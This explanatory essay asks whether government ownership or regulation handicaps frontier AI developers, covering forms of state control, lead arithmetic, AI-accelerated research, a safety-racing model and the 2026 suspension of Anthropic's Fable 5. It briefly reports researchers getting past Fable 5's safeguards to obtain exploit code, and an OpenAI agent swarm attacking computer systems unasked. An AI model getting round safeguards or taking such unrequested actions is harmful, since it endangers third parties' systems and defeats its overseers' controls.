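# Does government ownership or tight regulation handicap a frontier AI developer against less constrained rivals?

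## The argument and the kinds of government control

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and China has contenders such as DeepSeek. None of these belongs to a state, but governments have begun to influence what they build and release. A common objection to state control is that it will make a developer fall behind rivals that are free of it. State control here means any government power over what a developer builds, releases or does, from requiring it to file reports to owning it outright.

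Frontier developers compete first on capability, because a better model attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the next model. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investment, and puts Anthropic in front, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock market listing in preparation. The companies also compete for the fairly small number of researchers who know how to build such models. Their governments want the strategic advantage. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) quotes President Trump's worry that the United States will be in "a very bad position" if it does not win.

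Ferguson (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there are two races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. A handicap in one need not be a handicap in the other. A rule that slows every American developer equally does not change their ranking, but it may make the country lose ground to China. A government order against a single company can hurt that company badly but hardly change the country's position, provided another American developer is close behind.

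### From reporting duties to ownership

A government can control a developer without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes a staged escalation in the United States, and most of the stages already have a real example. In rough order of strength, the forms are:

- Reporting duties. The developer tells the government what it is training and what its safety tests found. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed duties of this kind under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry.
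- Pre-release review. Government staff test a model before the public or most customers can use it. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day channel for this, though some executives reportedly now think the government expects them to use it.
- Licensing. The developer needs a permit before it trains or releases a model. The June 2026 order rejected licensing for American developers. China comes closer to it, with filing and registration requirements for models.
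- Orders to withdraw or supply a model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 for a time. An order to supply works the other way round. That February, as jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, recounts, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service, and ended by designating the company a supply chain risk.
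- Equity stakes. The state holds shares in the developer, with or without a say in how it is run. The US government already has stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel, and in 2026 politicians proposed the same for AI developers.
- Full ownership. The staff work for the state, and the models and computers belong to it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has done this to a leading developer.

The order is only rough, because a shareholder without votes may interfere less than a licensing office does. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act for other goods, but it gives the government considerable power over a private company. A Fortune article quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* explains that the president can designate critical goods for which businesses must accept the government's contracts, and calls the threat against Anthropic "a sort of soft nationalization".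 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, introduced the term "soft nationalization" in 2024 for a gradual increase in government control over a developer that stays privately owned.

### The competitive argument

The claim that state control is a handicap needs four premises:

1. Control slows the developer that is under it.
2. The developer's rivals do not slow down as much.
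3. The lost time matters.
4. Nothing the state provides makes up for the loss.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He was there to answer for a data scandal, which gives some reason to suspect his motive but doesn't refute the argument.

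Tyler Cowen, an economist, made a fuller version of the argument in a March 2026 Free Press column, whose standfirst warns that America's enemies will not slow down. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he bases his case on what organisations can do. Private companies built the strongest models, even in China, where the state is far more involved in the economy. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, which is hard to imagine on a government pay scale. Governments also have a poor record of scaling up advanced software, he argues, and moving to bureaucratic procurement would ruin the companies that drive progress.

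The point about China supports the idea that private firms do this work better. But if the Chinese state interferes more than the American one, Chinese developers are handicapped too, and it is less obvious that rivals slow down less.

Cowen is also less hostile to control than the column's title, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, suggests. On the blog Marginal Revolution (2026), he describes an "off the books" system in which the big American developers keep the national security agencies informed and avoid alarming products, because they expect harsher rules if they don't. He thinks this informal control had worked fairly well until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, with a manageable burden on developers and the United States still ahead of China. He even wants a steady amount of control, because he thinks a government that feels it has no say will "lunge and take over the whole thing".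 He opposes a takeover or a deliberate slowdown, partly for a reason unrelated to speed. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI becomes the bad guy.

His objection to legislation is mostly about timing. He argues that if Congress had passed an AI law in 2024, the law would be badly out of date by now, because few outsiders then worried about AI agents that act on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours regulation but also worries that policy lags behind AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he notes that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies use, while political institutions have kept to their usual pace.

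Adam Thierer goes further than Cowen. In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a think tank where he is a senior fellow, he rejects both full government ownership and government shareholdings. He argues that markets reveal what works by letting many firms try things and fail, whereas under state ownership officials would decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches get built. In his view, review procedures and licences would slow everyone down, companies would put their effort into pleasing officials, and the United States would lose the private dynamism that made it a technological leader. He accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, so his argument does not apply to a good deal of ordinary rule-making.

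His main historical example is the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that set American airline routes and prices. Kahn found the agency so devoted to protecting existing airlines that he helped abolish it. His experience is good evidence that regulators come to shelter incumbents, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because the airlines faced little threat from foreign rivals that the board could not keep out, while a frontier developer does face such rivals.

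### Whether the lost time matters

A delay of some months would matter little in most industries, but it may matter more in AI because AI now helps to build AI. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) takes this point from Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril. Brose argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. In AI, the leader uses its better model to make the next one, improves faster than the follower, and may never be caught. If he is right, even a short delay could leave a developer permanently behind.

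In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that people who warn of losing the lead seldom say what the lead is in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. A lead might also vanish with the next release. Bauschard argues that a lead would matter only if it gave one side a specific capability against the other, such as a cyberattack that the victim could neither detect nor recover from. A Lawfare article accepts that American superiority brings benefits at the margin, but argues that AI should still face the same cost-benefit analysis as every other technology.

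Neither reply fully answers Brose's argument. If leads compound, a gap that looks marginal today will grow, and an ordinary weighing of tradeoffs would have to include that growth. The argument loses most of its urgency if leads don't compound or if followers can easily copy the leader.

### The case for more control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that the state has something to offer in return. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence and then superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The project might stop short of literal nationalization, with the government working with developers as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or forming a joint venture with them and the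 cloud companies.

Aschenbrenner's central reason is the risk of theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. He thinks a private company probably cannot keep its weights from Chinese intelligence without the state's help, in which case its lead is worth very little. He also does not want a chief executive to have sole control of something comparable to a nuclear weapon. And he expects competing companies to race through the most dangerous period, because none can give up part of its lead to work on safety unless the others do the same.

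Aschenbrenner concedes a lot to Cowen and Thierer. He says government is often late and clumsy, and he uses the atomic bomb project as an example. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for an early grant of about $6,000, and Leo Szilard believed that official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. So Aschenbrenner agrees that state control can slow a project and that the lost time matters enormously. They disagree over the last premise, whether anything the state provides makes up for the delay. Even there his argument may prove less than he wants, since a developer could perhaps get the state's help with security while keeping most decisions for itself.

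An article in Foreign Affairs applies the same premise to resources. Nuclear power, space travel and the internet came out of government programmes or relied heavily on public money, whereas private companies have scaled up AI largely by themselves. According to the article, that approach will reach its limits and eventually put the United States at a disadvantage against China. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a different kind of case. They want models that serve democratic values instead of corporate profits, and someone could agree with them and still think a nationalized developer would be slower.

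Cheng and Katzke doubted that anything like Aschenbrenner's single project would happen, because the parent companies are worth trillions of dollars, their AI divisions are closely integrated with the rest of the business, and American policymakers mostly believe in private competition. They expected the government to combine smaller powers as worries about national security grew, and they listed thirteen groups of these powers, including oversight of daily operations, limits on customers, and vetting of staff and shareholdings. They also predicted that Washington would not choose to slow American research unless China was party to an agreement. If they are right, fear of falling behind already influences which controls a government picks, and the controls it adopts should slow developers less than the worst cases in Thierer's essay.

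So far 2026 looks more like their account than Aschenbrenner's, though his dates have not yet arrived. According to the Cairo Review, soft nationalization is under way but formal nationalization is not close. It also describes officials, cloud companies and intelligence agencies improvising the decision on Fable 5, which does not fit the idea of a government carefully choosing the cheapest tool.

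Another answer to the competitive argument is that the slowdown is real but worthwhile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly builds its own successors. He also points to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

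Amodei's essay nonetheless treats a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He and Thiessen both think losing the lead would be terrible, but they differ on whether any of it can safely be given up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, though Karpf notes that the proposal comes from the company that is currently winning, and a common slowdown would tend to keep the companies in their current order. By December, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei was proposing principles for legislation that included a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and OpenAI wanted pacing too.

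### Whom a rule binds

Whether a rule slows a developer's rivals as much as the developer itself depends partly on whom the rule covers. An origin-based rule covers developers located in a country, wherever they sell, while a destination-based rule covers everyone who sells in that country, including foreign companies.

The order that shut off Fable 5 was an export control, which requires a company to get a licence before supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Washington could apply it to Anthropic because Anthropic is American. A Chinese developer with an equally capable model would have kept selling it. According to a column quoted on the blog New Savanna, the American government will hold the "on-off switch" if other countries come to depend on American models.

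The European Union's AI Act is destination-based, so it covers companies that put a model on the European market, whether they are in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Thierer told a congressional hearing that American developers risk being squeezed between European regulation and the mandates of American states. That burden may well be real, but Chinese developers who want European customers bear the European part of it too. Only an origin-based rule burdens home firms alone. A destination-based rule can still affect companies unequally, since one that earns much of its revenue in Europe has more to lose there than one that sells mainly at home.

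### Measuring a handicap

People on both sides speak of falling behind without saying by what measure, and there are at least three.

The first is the lead, the number of months a rival needs to reach a developer's current capability. The lead varies by capability. A developer might be eight months ahead of a rival in mathematics and level with it in robotics, which illustrates Bauschard's complaint.

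A release delay is the time a developer withholds a finished model while continuing to work on its successor. If a government takes 30 days to review a model that is otherwise ready, the release delay is 30 days, but the researchers can keep working throughout. A development slowdown is a lasting drop in how fast the developer improves its models, for instance because good staff have left or the company can no longer get enough chips. A government can cause either one without the other.

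Another measure is the developer's share of use or revenue, which can fall as customers leave even while its models remain the best. The Cairo Review predicts something like this abroad because, if Washington can cut off an American model through an opaque process, foreign companies have a reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even if those models are somewhat worse.

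## How a delay or a cost changes a developer's lead

Suppose a developer's released models are three months ahead of its nearest rival's. The government then starts testing each of the developer's models for 30 days before release. Customers get each model a month later, so the public lead falls to two months.

A one-month review before each release shortens a developer's lead by one month in total, even after ten reviews, because development continues during each review. Suppose the developer used to release models in January and July, and a rival matched them in April and October. The reviews move the releases to February and August, so the lead falls from three months to two and stays there. The exception is a developer that needs the income from one model to pay for the next, since a late release then also delays development.

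A development slowdown does accumulate. Let L be the lead in months and s the fraction by which the developer slows down, and assume that both companies improved at the same speed before. Each month the rival makes a full month's progress and the developer makes only 1 − s of a month's, so after T months the lead is

L − sT

With a 10% slowdown, a three-month lead is gone after 30 months. With 25% it lasts 12.

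| Slowdown | Life of a three-month lead | Life of a six-month lead | Extra speed needed to cancel the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 months | 120 months | about 5% |
| 10% | 30 months | 60 months | about 11% |
| 25% | 12 months | 24 months | about 33% |

The last column is larger than the first because outside help, such as extra compute from the state, multiplies a speed that has already fallen. A developer at 90% of its old speed must speed up by 11% to get back to 100%. If the rival slows down too, the lead shrinks at a rate set by the difference between the two slowdowns. A developer slowed by 10% against a rival slowed by 4% loses its three-month lead in 50 months instead of 30.

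On these numbers, a standing 30-day review reduces a developer's lead by as much as ten months of a 10% slowdown. The review is therefore the bigger concern over the next year, but rules that take up researchers' time every week are a bigger concern over the next five. The slowdown is much harder to measure than the review's delay, which is just the number of days between a finished model and its release, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have improved without the rule.

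### How long the current leads are

The size of the American lead is uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to measure it among its open research questions. Most public estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, this comparison gives a rough estimate of the gap between China and the United States.

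*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the models themselves had not changed since. The measured lag grows by a day for every day without a new release, so the measurement date alone can change it by a month, as much as a 30-day review would.

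The gap also depends on the test. On an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its October launch, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes was ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. In cybersecurity it is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of October 2026, reached that figure with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months with slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

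The shorter estimates may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

If the general lead is four months, a 10% slowdown would use it up in 40 months, and a 30-day review would take away about a quarter of it at once. Leads among the American companies are much smaller. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. A month's delay to just one of them could change the order.

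### Copying

A rival can build on others' work by reading published research and by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires only enough access to the stronger model to collect its answers, so the rival doesn't need to steal the weights. Even the news that something works helps a follower. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay sceptical of racing, argues that the first country to build human-level AI would set off a rush by others, who would then know that it can be done and would increasingly know how. The essay reports finding no answer, among people who favour the race, to what the winner would do with its lead of a year or two.

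Copying limits what a developer can gain from being free of control. If rivals can reproduce any released model within four months, a developer that doubles its research speed still has a public lead of no more than four months. Copying also reduces the harm from a slowdown. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, a 10% slowdown at the leader also slows the rival by 5%, and the three-month lead lasts 60 months instead of 30. A release delay partly holds back the rival too, because the rival cannot distil a model that is not yet on sale.

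How much of China's progress comes from distillation is in dispute. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes that accusation, further complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI's first public report on its efforts against distillation. Moonshot had already replied that the jump in its earlier Kimi K3 came from original design work, including a new optimiser and changes to the model's attention mechanism.

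After American companies tightened their defences against distillation, little came from Chinese developers for about two months, and many people took this as an admission that they depended on it. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. 佘 argues that an upgrade made under the new defences disproves the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The upgrade does count against total dependence, but it is weak evidence against partial dependence, since Moonshot could have used answers collected before the defences were tightened. A denial from Moonshot wouldn't settle the question, because the company would deny distillation whether or not it had relied on it. The American companies also have an interest in making the accusation.

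Developers believe that sharing information shortens their leads. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's training results in November, he conceded that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He thought shared safety standards were worth that disadvantage.

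### When AI speeds up AI research

The arithmetic so far is based on steady progress. But Chris Brose's argument that a leader in AI may never be caught depends on better models helping to build still better ones.

In the simplest case, capability grows exponentially. Suppose it doubles every six months on some scale. A follower three months behind is then always at about 71% of the leader's level. The gap grows from 29 points when the leader is at 100 to 117 points a year later, when the leader is at 400, but the follower still reaches each level three months late.

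Now suppose growth is faster than exponential, so that the first doubling takes a year, the next six months and the next three. The leader is about 1.2 times as capable as a follower three months behind after one doubling, and twice as capable after three. The delay also grows if it is measured by how long the follower, at its current pace, would take to reach the leader's present level. Brose needs the delay to grow, but this isn't quite enough for his argument. If the follower's research speeds up in the same way once it reaches the same level, it will still arrive three months late. To pull away for good, the leader has to get something from being first that the follower won't get later, for instance by buying up the available chips or sabotaging the follower's work. The three months could also matter in themselves if the leader can do something decisive in that time.

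The 2026 evidence on the strength of this feedback is mixed. The largest estimate comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had unusual access to Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are still very unsure how to interpret it.

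In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a more ordinary explanation: Anthropic, whose progress doubled in speed in late 2025, may have made the same jump as OpenAI, only later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited AI researchers for that. He points out that each company has sped up once, and that the frontier as a whole is not moving at four times its old pace.

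OpenAI's evidence is about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later training that teaches it to reason and follow instructions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of figures for 13 OpenAI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

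gw (2026) gives a less dramatic account in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and had spare compute to use on it. That would produce a steep drop in loss without any help from AI. A drop in loss also doesn't translate neatly into capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stressing that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Broad capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s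 perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how much AI speeds up its own research. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", with some parts of the work automated and humans still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said at the end of November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two accounts could both be true if AI speeds up coding and debugging while something else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, sets the overall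 pace. But they are far apart, and a chief executive has commercial reasons to emphasise self-improvement.

AI has produced less impressive results in direct tests of its ability to do research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just invented and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This shows that AI could not yet replace researchers on a whole project in October, though it may still make them faster.

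Together, the figures are consistent with anything from a modest speed-up to more than a doubling. None of them shows followers falling further behind. In Raschka's data, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag may be different for unreleased models, but if a leader had begun to pull away, the public figures should show some sign of it by now.

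The feedback changes which rules set a developer back most. When progress doubles in speed, a 30-day halt in development loses as much capability as a 60-day halt did before. A rule on how a developer uses AI internally could set it back much further. If AI were responsible for all of Anthropic's estimated doubling, a law that barred the company from using its models for research would halve its speed, and a three-month lead over an unrestricted rival would be gone in six months. With a speed-up of 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, the lead would last about 13 months.

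### Cutting safety to keep a lead

A developer afraid of losing its lead can also protect it by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

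How much teams want to win depends on their enmity, e. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper calculates the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams picks a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. Here e is the enmity between teams and µ is how much capability matters to winning. If µ = 1 and two teams have full enmity (e = 1), each takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the two teams had half as much enmity, they would take every precaution and the risk would be zero. Raising µ also makes the race safer, because skipping precautions helps a team less when capability matters more.

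The most capable team wins in every version of the model. Teams cut their precautions to get ahead, but in equilibrium this doesn't change their ranking.

More surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn their own capabilities, because a weak team then knows that it has to gamble. If they learn each other's as well, the leader is only as careful as the distance to its closest rival allows, and with these numbers the risk is again 67%. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, however, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than to know only its own. These results are a problem for Pachocki's plan to publish measurements of progress. But Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes trust harder to build, and without trust the developers are unlikely to agree on a common limit.

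The paper's model has no government, but it can include one. Suppose the capabilities are public, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and both teams have full enmity. Without a law, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Now suppose a law forces full precautions, a safety level of 1, on the leader alone. The rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader loses because of the law, but the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad it would be for the rival to succeed. The enmity parameter, e, measures this, and people who argue about China mostly disagree about it. If the law required full precautions of both teams, the leader would win and there would be no risk of disaster.

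The model leaves out most of what the rest of this section covers. It has a single race with one finish, whereas real developers release a new AI system every few months and can recover from a loss. Each team's capability is fixed at the start, so no team slows down, copies a rival or gets faster with AI's help. In the model, all teams have the same enmity towards each other. Safety work always slows a team down, whereas in practice a company whose agents break into other firms' computers may lose more time to the consequences than it saved by skipping the tests.

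## What rules and government orders have cost AI developers so far

Laws in the European Union and California already bind frontier developers, and in June 2026 a US government order took Anthropic's best model off the market for 18 days. The laws have probably cost developers little compared with their revenue and spending. The cost of the order is harder to estimate, because Anthropic lost few sales but its customers and investors were left wondering when the next order would come.

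### Standing duties in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025. Their developers have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

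California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that, according to KPMG, also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

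A company can probably meet most of the obligations in these three state laws with one set of documents. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws as an apparently coordinated set with the same scope, definitions and core obligations. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants one federal law to replace the states' rules because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". That is a fair worry about state AI laws in general, but it applies less to these three.

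*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), in which the free-market think tank AEI compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Tyler Cowen has complained that an AI law passed in 2024 would be badly out of date by now. The state laws partly answer this complaint because the developer writes its own safety framework and can revise it when the technology changes.

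There are few public estimates of what these laws cost a frontier developer, but a deliberately high guess gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a company employs 200 people solely on compliance at $1 million a year each, or $200 million in total. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. At that quarterly rate, the compliance staff would cost 0.3% of revenue. The largest penalty under SB 53, $1 million per violation, equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, so a developer has much more reason to worry about breaking the European law than about the routine work of following it.

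Money may be the wrong measure, since a lead depends on researchers' time. But even if the laws slowed development by 2%, a four-month lead would last more than 16 years. The actual slowdown may well be smaller, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before any of these laws required one.

### Late launches in Europe

Europeans have had to wait for some AI products. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that the company had not given it enough information. In June 2024 Meta put off its AI assistant in Europe when the same regulator objected to its plan to train on users' public posts, and released it there in March 2025.

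Both delays came from disputes over privacy law, not from the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply when the disputes began. Worry about future rules may still have played some part, since Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from Europe in 2024 because it found European regulation too unpredictable. All of these were release delays, and only in one market. Anthropic launched Fable 5 worldwide on a single day in June 2026, ten months after the Act's duties began, but European customers lost access three days later because of a US government order.

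### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers then got round Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble.

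On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In a blog post that Fortune (2026) quoted, the company wrote that the letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern.

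The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, and has done so fairly regularly for chips going to China. Those letters concern particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreigner. Rasser adds that the law is unsettled on whether a foreigner who uses a model on American servers has received an export, since the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

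Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reports that all eight could write the same exploit. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, mentions a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If that is right, the letter was less of a surprise to the company than to its customers. Anthropic's test is fairly persuasive, and the government has not published evidence to counter it, but the company had a strong incentive to play the problem down.

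The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and passes suspicious ones to the weaker Opus 4.8. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. *Redeploying Fable 5* also lists promises to the government: early access to new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside its testers, teams for joint research and "a significant compute allocation". The promises have no end date, so unlike the shutdown, they could slow development a little for years.

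### How many customers Anthropic lost

Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that programmers use to send requests to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis*, a study of OpenRouter's June traffic, found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6% while the share of GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose to 6.7%. It concluded that Anthropic had lost share to GLM. The table gives the study's weekly figures for five of the companies, with total traffic in trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

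| Week in June | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM) | DeepSeek | Google | OpenAI | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 10.5% | 3.4% | 24 |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 29 |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 32 |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 4.5% | 32 |

The 3.1-point drop is measured from launch week, when customers were trying out a new model. Measured from the week before, Anthropic's share fell only 1.5 points, from 19.1%. Its traffic grew from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week to 5.6 trillion in the last, with Fable 5 switched off. If it had kept its 19.1% share, it would have had about 6.1 trillion in the last week, so it ended June roughly 8% short.

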